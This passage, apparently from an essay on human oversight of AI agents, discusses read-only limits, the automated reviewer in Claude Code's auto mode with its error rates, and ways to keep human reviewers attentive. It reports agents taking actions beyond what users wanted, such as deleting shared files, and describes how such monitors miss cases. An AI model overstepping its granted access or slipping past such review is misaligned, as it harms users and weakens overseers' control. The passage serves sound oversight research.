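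Limits enforced by software, such as the read-only access that would have been enough in the OpenClaw case, don't depend on the user's attention. If the account couldn't delete shared files, the command would fail even if the user clicked Allow. But when a task requires deleting some files, such a limit can't distinguish the right deletions from the wrong ones. When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible.

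Automated review gives some of the supervisor's checking to a model that doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model compares riskier actions with what the user has asked for and blocks those that seem to go beyond it. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, and the company counts these as harmless actions blocked by mistake. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

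Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of which go too far. At these rates, the reviewing model would wrongly block about 40 actions and correctly block about 17, letting 3 through. A person who checked every blocked action would review about 57 instead of 10,000, and might manage to do so carefully. But when auto mode blocks an action, it normally tells the agent to find a safer way, and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who was reading each one carefully. Like the agent, the reviewing model is a version of Claude, so their errors may be correlated.

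None of these tools changes what the supervisor is trying to achieve. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight software, designers can't stop someone with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but motivating and satisfying work may make good intentions more likely. Employers can do more by counting review as part of the job and allowing time for it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check a sample of the work when a reviewer has approved many changes in a row. Training can also help. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter deliberate errors in training become better at spotting errors later.

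A supervisor who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention. But Sterz and colleagues point out that if she has to file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the paperwork. An employer could also ask her to explain a random sample of her approvals, so that she couldn't count on avoiding paperwork by approving an output.
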